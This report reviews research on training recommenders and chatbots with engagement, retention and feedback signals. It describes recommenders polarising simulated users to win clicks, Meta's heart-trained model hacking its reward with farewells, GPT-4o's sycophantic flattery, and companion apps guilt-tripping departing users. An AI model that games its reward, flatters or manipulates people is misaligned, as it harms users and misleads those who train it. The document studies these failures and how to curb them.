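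These two cases are the strongest evidence that people leave what disappoints them. Clickbait gets clicks, but after enough disappointing articles some people stop opening the app. The cases also show that short tests can mislead. Based on a launch test of a week or two, Facebook would have dropped the quality filters and YouTube would have kept the tabloid videos. Meta's 14-day test of the return question was just as short, but complaints fell, so the change it tested looks more like adding quality filters than removing them.

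### Other reasons to stay

Tracking return visits for longer helps to expose clickbait but not habit, because a habit can last for years and raises every measure of retention while it lasts. The social media use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems includes visits that a platform would count as loyalty.

People also keep using a service when they have no good alternative. A parent may dislike an app but open it daily because the school announces closures there. A teenager can't easily leave the app where their friends make plans, however bad the feed gets. High retention on such a service is weak evidence that its ranking is good.

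An experiment deals with part of this problem, because random assignment gives both groups similar schools and friends, so a difference in retention between them has to come from the ranking. But the experiment will understate any harm to people who are disappointed and can't leave. The ranking can also add to the pressure to return, for instance by prioritizing posts where a friend is waiting for a reply. The chronological-feed experiments measured effects only on the people viewing the feed, so they would miss what happens when a ranking change reaches everyone and a person's friends start behaving differently too.

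Some people leave because a service worked. Someone who finds a flat stops opening the property app, and a chatbot that fixes a problem for good may lose the next visit. A fall in retention is therefore a useful warning on a service people expect to need again. A rise is much harder to interpret, because retention data don't distinguish satisfaction from dependence.

### When changing the user pays

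A recommender can also raise retention by changing what people want. Training on only the next click doesn't reward this. But many researchers train recommenders by reinforcement learning over a long horizon, which aims to increase the sum of rewards over many future steps. The recommender that Wang and colleagues modified works this way, with later rewards counting for less. If showing someone a post today makes them easier to please next month, the extra clicks next month count in favour of showing it.

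Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a simple case in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender shows a person 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side makes these users more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of social media users.

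A recommender that showed this user 30 left-wing posts, with no change in the user's views, could expect 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it showed ten right-wing posts first, and that these raised the chance of a click on a left-wing post to x. It could then expect

10 × 0.1 + 20 × x = 1 + 20x clicks,

which is more than 12 if x is above 0.55. With 100 posts to show, the detour pays if x is above 0.43, barely more than where the user started. Over a longer horizon, then, smaller changes in a person are worth causing. A recommender that looked only at the next click would never begin, because the first right-wing post costs it 0.3 of a click.

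The trained recommender learned to use this strategy on all four users who weren't centrists. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the other side, and the rest showing posts the user was now more likely to click. It didn't use the strategy on the centrist, because nothing it did would change that user's views. It also used the same three phases on four new users with different starting views.

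Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different when its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition doesn't depend on the software's intent, and researchers can check it in a simulation. The tampering gained very little. A crude strategy did about as well by choosing posts at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Training still produced the polarising strategy every time the researchers repeated it.

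The researchers wrote the simulation's polarisation rule themselves, for five users and three sources. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such a weakness in users if it exists, but not how often real people have it or whether a company's recommender could find it among everything else that affects what people click.

### Penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a different weakness in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) and tried to remove the incentive to exploit it. They represented each user's taste and each item as a direction, like a compass bearing. Users got more out of items whose direction was closer to their taste. All users started with a taste near 130 degrees, but those whose tastes moved near certain other bearings chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. Users also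 tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, an assumption adapted from economics.

A long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes away from where they began and made them more alike. A recommender that looked only at the next choice had the same effect, but much more weakly. A developer therefore can't rule out such changes just by keeping the horizon short.

To measure the damage, Carroll and colleagues scored what people consumed by three sets of tastes: their current ones, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. To apply the penalty, the researchers rewarded the total of all three scores rather than engagement alone, so an item received less reward if only the changed person would want it.

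| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but the things it got people to consume had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. A platform that measured only engagement would have picked it as the best of the four. With the penalty, tastes stayed much closer to where they started and to where they would have drifted under random recommendations. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company would probably disagree. Because the penalised recommender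 was trained on the total, the jump in that total is less impressive than it looks.

A real platform can't directly observe its users' tastes, or the tastes they would otherwise have had. The researchers therefore trained a model to infer both from 7,500 simulated histories of what people had seen and chosen, then trained new recommenders on users simulated by this model. The penalty still worked, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. The model's estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly understated the harm done by the unpenalised one. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was close, at 15.15, but its estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17, more than double the true figure.

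Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would gain from changing users' preferences, and they note that real settings may not have this property. They also assumed they knew how preferences turn into choices. They wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice.

It is harder to decide which changes to penalise. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender and comes to love it has drifted from their original tastes, so the penalty applies. Wang and colleagues wanted their topic reward to "nudge the users toward the desired user behavior patterns", in this case toward a little more variety, which few people would object to. Return visits don't show whether a change was welcome, because the person may come back either way.

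For a chat model, it is unclear what baseline to use. A platform can estimate what people would come to want if it picked posts at random, but a chatbot developer would learn nothing from generating random text. The developer could compare people who use the new model with people who use the previous version, or with people who use no chatbot. But the previous version may already have changed its users, and people who use no chatbot also miss whatever they would have learned from one.

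## What happened when chatbots were rewarded for reactions and return visits?

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company rewarded a chatbot for keeping people talking, then counted how many came back over the next month.

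### Longer conversations at Chai

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then trained a smaller reward model on millions of logged replies from the app, labeled by what users did next. The simplest version labeled a reply good if the user wrote back and bad if the conversation stopped. Another labeled a reply bad if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one.

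Chai used best-of-N selection, choosing from four replies each time, and left the chatbot's weights unchanged. Selecting replies with a reward model trained on 12 million logged replies to predict whether the user would write back made conversations 51 per cent longer. The abstract gives an increase of "up to 70%", but the largest in the experiments is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a differently fine-tuned chatbot. In a separate test, choosing from sixteen replies instead of four added about 14 per cent. Compounding this with the 51 per cent gain gives 71 per cent, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from.

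For the retention test, Chai gave separate groups of at least 10,000 new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to a group with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

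If 10 in 100 new users would normally still be chatting on day 30, a 30 per cent increase means 13.

Selecting for longer conversations increased length the most but retention the least. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back twice as many extra people. Chai's star ratings fit this pattern. A reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, while one trained to seek the maximum four stars lengthened them by 1.2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. Removing what disappointed people also had long-term benefits at Facebook and YouTube.

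The gain in retention grew over the month, so it wasn't just novelty. But satisfaction and habit would both produce a growing gain, and Irvine and colleagues measured nothing that could distinguish them. They didn't ask users about their mood or loneliness, or whether they wished they had spent less time in the app. They treated long conversations and return visits as evidence that users found the chatbot captivating, on the assumption that captivated users would talk for longer and come back.

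### Hearts at Meta

Meta trained the chatbot itself. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn more hearts.

The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predict retention. They compared new users' first-day feedback with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for first-day usage. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning (an odds ratio of 1.08). The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If half of new users normally returned, 8 per cent higher odds would correspond to a return rate of 51.9 per cent.

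This is weak support for using hearts in place of retention, because keen users may both give more hearts and return more often. Hearts are also rare, at about one per thousand replies. Meta's strongest training raised the rate from 0.100 to 0.128 per cent. If the ratio means hearts per reply, and the whole correlation were causal, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02 per cent.

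The reward model learned from a million conversations, a tenth of which had hearts. It did well on the usual measures. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also correlated closely (0.95) with how many hearts those versions went on to receive. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because users rarely give them hearts.

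Han and colleagues therefore combined the reward model for hearts with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions with different weights on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
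|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 16 per cent. The score comes from the helpfulness reward model, not from users, and only differences between such scores are meaningful, not percentage changes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a noticeable but modest loss.

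The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Meta had picked hearts as a sign that people would return, but the model learned to end conversations. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. After training on hearts, the moderate version answered one greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat, and the aggressive version answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

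The goodbyes hardly count as manipulation, because a person who says hello and gets a farewell is more likely to be puzzled than won over, and would probably rate the reply badly if asked. The mistake is in the reward model, so better training data should help. Han and colleagues suggest another fix, counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high.

The change in tone is harder to judge. The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Here the reward model had predicted people's reactions correctly. Meta published no measure of wellbeing or return visits from the test, so it is unclear whether those people were better off. A warmer reply to someone having a bad day may be an improvement, or it may be the kind of empty encouragement that simulated therapy users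 rewarded in experiments by Williams and colleagues.

Meta's averages across a million prompts could also hide harm to a few people, such as the 2 per cent of users whom Williams and colleagues' models singled out. The low scores for refusals show that real users, like the simulated ones, sometimes reward a chatbot for doing the wrong thing. The safety reward may have limited the damage, since violations rose by less than 1.5 percentage points.

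### Predicting the next message

Few people tap a heart, but many react in their next message, by saying thanks or complaining. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, tried to use such reactions without collecting any. They wrote 30 positive follow-ups, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." A language model then estimated how likely a user would be to send each of them after a given answer. The reward was

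average log-probability of the positive follow-ups − average log-probability of the negative ones.

The researchers had a chat model write several answers to each request and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers against those of a version of GPT-4, with a correction for length. The win rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 28.7 to 33.2 per cent. For Alibaba's Qwen2, it fell slightly, from 29.7 to 28.8 per cent. It rose to 34.3 per cent after the researchers fine-tuned the scoring model on written feedback that had been reworded to sound like a user's reply.

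With the subtraction, the score picked the answer that people preferred 66 per cent of the time on average. The positive follow-ups alone picked it 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. An answer may make "thank you" likely simply because it comes at a point in the conversation where people say thank you, as with Meta's goodbyes.

This method is cheap and worked on general tests of helpfulness, but it offers no obvious protection against flattery, because users also thank a chatbot that flatters them. The language model also predicts how someone would react right after reading the answer, before they could discover any errors in it.

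### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' reactions more influence over a chatbot that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It hasn't published the weights or said what the main signal was.

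Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the sycophancy was obvious, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

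The withdrawn model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This fits the definition of manipulation much better than Meta's goodbyes do. Users did prefer these answers, so testing the model on more users in the same way would only have confirmed that preference.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Press reports suggest that return visits, a seemingly natural measure of that satisfaction, had already been higher for the sycophantic version.

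*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the company was treating the share of people who returned each day or week as an important measure. OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it did too much to prolong conversations and validate users.

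OpenAI's account is compatible with this. The company lists "usage patterns" among what it compares in such tests, along with thumbs and side-by-side preferences. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits therefore probably helped HH win, although OpenAI hasn't published the figures, and neither it nor the Times says they were part of the training reward. Return visits didn't expose the flattery even in a launch test, where a signal is under far less pressure than in training. The length of the test isn't public, and a longer one might have had a different result.

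The reaction to HH also shows how averages can mislead. Most testers liked it, but the most vocal users hated it within hours of launch. When one of them asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, HH replied that it had potential.

Besides thumbs ratings, GPT-4o was trained on which of two answers users picked, in comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes much of the model's popularity to this training. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates despite warnings from some staff. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two views are easier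 to reconcile if complaints and praise should be treated differently, as Chai's results suggest they might.

None of these projects trained a model directly on return visits. Chai selected replies by whether people kept talking or asked for a different reply, and Meta used heart reactions. Han and colleagues name retention as a signal for future work but warn that it is hard to model, for much the same reasons as in feeds. Judging what a retention reward would teach a chatbot therefore requires looking at why people return to chatbots.

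### Liking it less, wanting it more

Some people come back to a chatbot because they have grown attached to it. When OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o, about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt by users who found its successor cold. Those users may have been losing something good for them, or something they had come to depend on.

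Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more, so usage data can't settle whether heavy use causes harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Some of those who lost touch with reality that spring and summer had been coming back daily, for hours at a time, and each of those days would count as a success under a retention metric.

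A randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gives better evidence of cause and effect. It assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that differed in how much they acted as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from a model's internal activity in any amount. Adding it made a Llama model joke, talk about having feelings and express interest in the relationship, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Participants talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics.

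The trial separates liking (how pleasant an experience is) from wanting (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more as they enjoy it less.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the distant ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the distant ones.

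Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and the gap widened over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, those who had used these versions also scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the same versions had no clear effect on that intention a month later.

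In the month-long trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more develops this pattern. The estimate is one in 11 when people who discuss personal matters with a relationship-seeking version are compared with people who discuss politics with a distant one. The pattern is a trend over four weeks, not a clinical diagnosis. The largest group, 45 per cent, came to both like and want their chatbot more.

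The extra wanting does not seem to have reflected a real benefit. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). They also had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. People who had talked about personal matters scored slightly worse on emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That difference may reflect a benefit from the political conversations more than a harm from the personal ones, because people who discussed politics for a month ended up better off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once. This last comparison is weaker, because the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two studies at random.

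These results suggest that ratings and return visits would reward friendliness differently. Ratings of a single conversation favour it strongly, while ratings after a month favour it much less. A reward for return visits might keep favouring it, since the wish for more AI companionship remained after most of the extra enjoyment had faded. Kirk and colleagues couldn't test this directly because participants returned on a set schedule. They also steered the model rather than training it on a reward.

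The effect also seems to have a limit. Attachment and the wish for more companionship peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5 and fell at the maximum of 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion put people off. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on this scale, so a developer who trained for attachment would have room to move up the scale before users pushed back.

### Replies to a goodbye

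Companion apps can also keep users more crudely, by making it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a character and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies by hand.

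On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, had no such replies.

The audit can't show that rewards for engagement made the apps try to keep users from leaving, because it didn't cover how the companies trained their models. A character might plead with a user to stay because the novels and scripts in its training data are full of people who do. Chai also doesn't fit the reward explanation well. It is the only company here known to have rewarded replies for keeping people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, although its 2025 models may have had little in common with the 2023 chatbot.

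The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and answered questions about whether they would stop using the app. The second experiment used a plainer neutral goodbye.

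| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to tell you | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| You're leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| I exist only for you | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Curiosity drove the response to the "one more thing" reply, and irritation accounted for some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, apparently to spare the chatbot's feelings.

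Chai's simplest label marks a reply as good if the user writes back, so all of these would count as successes, including the angry ones. A chatbot that grabbed the user's arm and got "weirdo..." back would earn the reward. Rewarding Meta's hearts would probably favor the opposite behavior, since people give them to warm farewells. The choice of signal could therefore determine whether a chatbot learns to end conversations early or prolong them.

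Return visits look like a better signal than further messages, at least for the most blatant tactics. Grabbing the user's arm, pleading and demanding an answer all made people more inclined to quit the app. But the "one more thing" reply held people longest and didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would leave, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Stated intentions about an imaginary app are only a rough guide to what people do, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't track whether anyone came back. If people did act on those intentions, a retention reward would discourage the blatant tactics but not the "one more thing" reply.

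ChatGPT similarly tended to end answers by hinting at more to come. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI has been reducing this "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 amid users' frustration with the chatbot's personality.

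## Are people's stated preferences harder to exploit than their clicks?

The case for using stated preferences is that people may disapprove, when asked, of something they couldn't resist. A company that counted messages would have considered the "one more thing" reply to a goodbye a success. If it had asked people about the reply, it would have learned that they found it manipulative.

### From a survey answer to a ranking formula

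A platform can ask users about one post, video or answer (an item-level survey) or about their whole experience, such as how satisfied they are with the app or with life in general (a user-level survey). Item-level responses are much easier to use for ranking because each one is about a particular item.

Suppose people watch a billion videos a day on a platform. If the platform asks about one viewing in ten thousand, and one person in fifty answers, it gets 2,000 answers a day. Engineers train a model to predict those answers from the video, the viewer's history and other people's reactions. The model can then estimate what any viewer would say about any video, and the ranking formula multiplies that estimate by a weight, just as it does for a predicted like. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised were already using item-level surveys, and several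 platforms had built such models.

Random sampling gives surveys one advantage over clicks. A small group of very active users supplies most of a platform's likes, and some people report posts to hurt a rival. Neither group can skew a survey this way if the platform decides who gets asked and about what.

The predictions are poor, though. One platform told the workshop that their correlation with people's real answers was typically about 0.2, although some did better. If predictions and answers were both normally distributed, a model that accurate would put two posts in the right order 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. A ranker can still benefit from weak predictions because it has so many posts to choose from. Out of 1,000 posts, the one with the highest prediction would on average be 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical post in the viewer's opinion,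 compared with 3.2 if the predictions were perfect. For a chat model that writes new text, even a correlation of 0.2 is doubtful, because the predictor has not been trained on anyone's opinions of similar text.

Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. Because people tend to rate generously, YouTube offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. The answers may then partly reflect the company's preference rather than the users'. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched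 its existing measures of misinformation.

Even so, weak predictions of users' answers to a vague question did some good at Facebook. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The same question didn't help Meta's researchers predict return visits, so a survey can pick out bad posts even when it doesn't predict loyalty. The fall is good evidence because nobody had asked users whether the posts were true. But publishers had little time in 15 days to learn what the new formula favoured, whereas a chat model in training adapts to its reward from the first update.

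Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and his co-authors knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Questions about the whole experience

User-level surveys come closer to what a platform should care about, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. When Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and those kept on the old one for six months. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 per cent, again with no effect on wellbeing.

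According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of exactly 0.05, a company needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people

in each group who answer the survey. For a shift of 0.01 it needs about 157,000. That is feasible for a large platform checking one big change, but not for scoring individual posts or replies.

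Narrow survey questions work better than broad ones. Meta regularly asked people whether they had seen bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week, and platforms have been able to change the answers to questions like these. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average change of 1 per cent might be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users, and a feed full of diet videos that has little effect on most people could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

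A wellbeing survey would be hard for a model to exploit, but mainly because its answers are hard to change by any means, good or bad.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) is the most thorough public comparison of what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported, for each tweet, what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they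 also judged the tweet's slant and its hostility to the other side.

Comparing the two sets shows what the ranking added beyond people's own choice of whom to follow:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
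| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. But they wanted the political tweets Twitter picked less than whatever their contacts had posted most recently, so for politics engagement was less useful than recency.

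Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the top ten of about twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and more happiness. The timeline also had less partisan content and less hostility.

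But it achieved the last two almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on the opposing side. The timeline also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side, compared with Twitter's own.

This was an exploratory analysis of a simulated feed that nobody used. It relied on people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them. There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to keep. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline had much less hostile content and didn't narrow people's exposure to the other side. But that fix depends on the researchers' view of what is good for people as well as on what people said they wanted.

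### Choosing a feed for someone else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found that young Americans' stated preferences differed from their engagement. Participants aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they would like to see similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but hadn't engaged with such sources any more than with low-quality ones. The researchers kept only people who engaged with low-quality news and gave it one coin or none, so the study can't show how common this gap is.

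Twenty of these people then each built a news feed from 15 posts for an invented reader: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed sorted by total engagement did, and mixed left and right about as much. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content".

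The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Milli's participants said whether they personally wanted more tweets like this one. Someone who honestly says no to every tweet from a politician they dislike ends up with a one-sided feed that they never asked for. Kim and colleagues asked people to design a whole feed for someone else, which invites them to think about balance and what a responsible editor would do. Balance was also easier to achieve because the researchers had chosen 15 posts with a mixture of views. The comparison feed wasn't personalised, so it didn't tend to show people their own side.

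Milli's study is the better guide to what would happen if a platform added an ordinary item-level survey to its ranking, because it was much larger and people judged tweets from their own feeds. Kim's shows that people can give more public-spirited answers when asked a more public-spirited question. Neither shows that a platform could predict people's answers well enough to rank by them.

### Biases people disown and biases they stand by

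Asking people to reflect seems to correct fairly well for engagement driven by outrage. People reply to a furious political tweet, then say they would rather not see more like it. Reflection should also help with present bias, since a viewer who clicks on another celebrity video at midnight can still admit that it wasn't worth the time. In both cases, people already have the information and standards they need to object to their own behaviour, and a survey lets them do so.

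Favouring one's own side is different, because a stated preference removes a bias only if the person disowns it. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier Facebook study, in which engagement ranking showed people more content from their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Many people would be embarrassed to favour their own race in a survey, but few are embarrassed to prefer their own party.

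People can also endorse something because they lack information. Two of Kim's participants wanted to build a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so they chose much the same attention-grabbing posts as the engagement feed. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot is often in the same position. They may want the truth and rate an answer highly because they believe it is true.

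People's liking for being agreed with combines both problems. When they like an answer because it flattered them, they rarely realize this and instead think the chatbot understood the situation.

### What annotators' choices have taught chatbots

Chatbot developers have relied on stated preferences from the start. An annotator who reads two answers and picks the better one is answering an item-level survey, usually with more time and clearer instructions than a user surveyed while scrolling. Thumbs ratings, which contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, fall between a click and a survey.

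*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices favour agreement, using an AI grader to score how strongly each answer in three public collections of human comparisons validated the user. In about 92 per cent of cases, the grader matched human judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate. The last column covers only cases where the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, such as insisting that a cruel act was fair.

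| Collection | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap (points) | Gap on mistaken moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

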